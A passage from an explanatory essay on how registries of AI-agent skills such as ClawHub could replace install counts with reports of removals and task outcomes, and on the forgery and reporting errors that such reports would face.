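A registry would need to regularly check any weights it gives to these signals. Xiong and Zhang tested whether downloads, stars and five other features were associated with a skill remaining on ClawHub. In the March data, skills that remained tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June data they tended to have more. Among the June skills that had existed since March, those that remained again tended to have fewer.

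### Publishing what happened after the install

An install count would correct itself sooner if it left out users who had tried a skill and removed it. If 600 of A's 1,020 users had removed it within a week, and 100 of B's 980 had, a count of current users would put B ahead by 880 to 420. A registry could also publish the share of tasks that each skill completed, broken down by kind of task, so that a family with five calendars could see how each skill had performed for similar families.

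Agents would probably respond to reports of outcomes. In the mock shop, raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star had a larger effect on their choices than doubling its number of reviews. Forgers would then gain more from faking outcomes than from faking installs, so the reports would need the same checks as a count of verified use.

Honest reports can be wrong too. An agent may record a success because the booking went through, without noticing that the meeting is in the wrong time zone. The user who misses the meeting will discover the error but may never report it to the registry. Asking users later whether the task succeeded would catch some of these errors, but it would interrupt people who had delegated the task to avoid thinking about it.

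Outcome data also exist only for tools that somebody uses. Publishing outcomes therefore works best when a small share of use is reserved for the alternative, so that evidence about it keeps accumulating.
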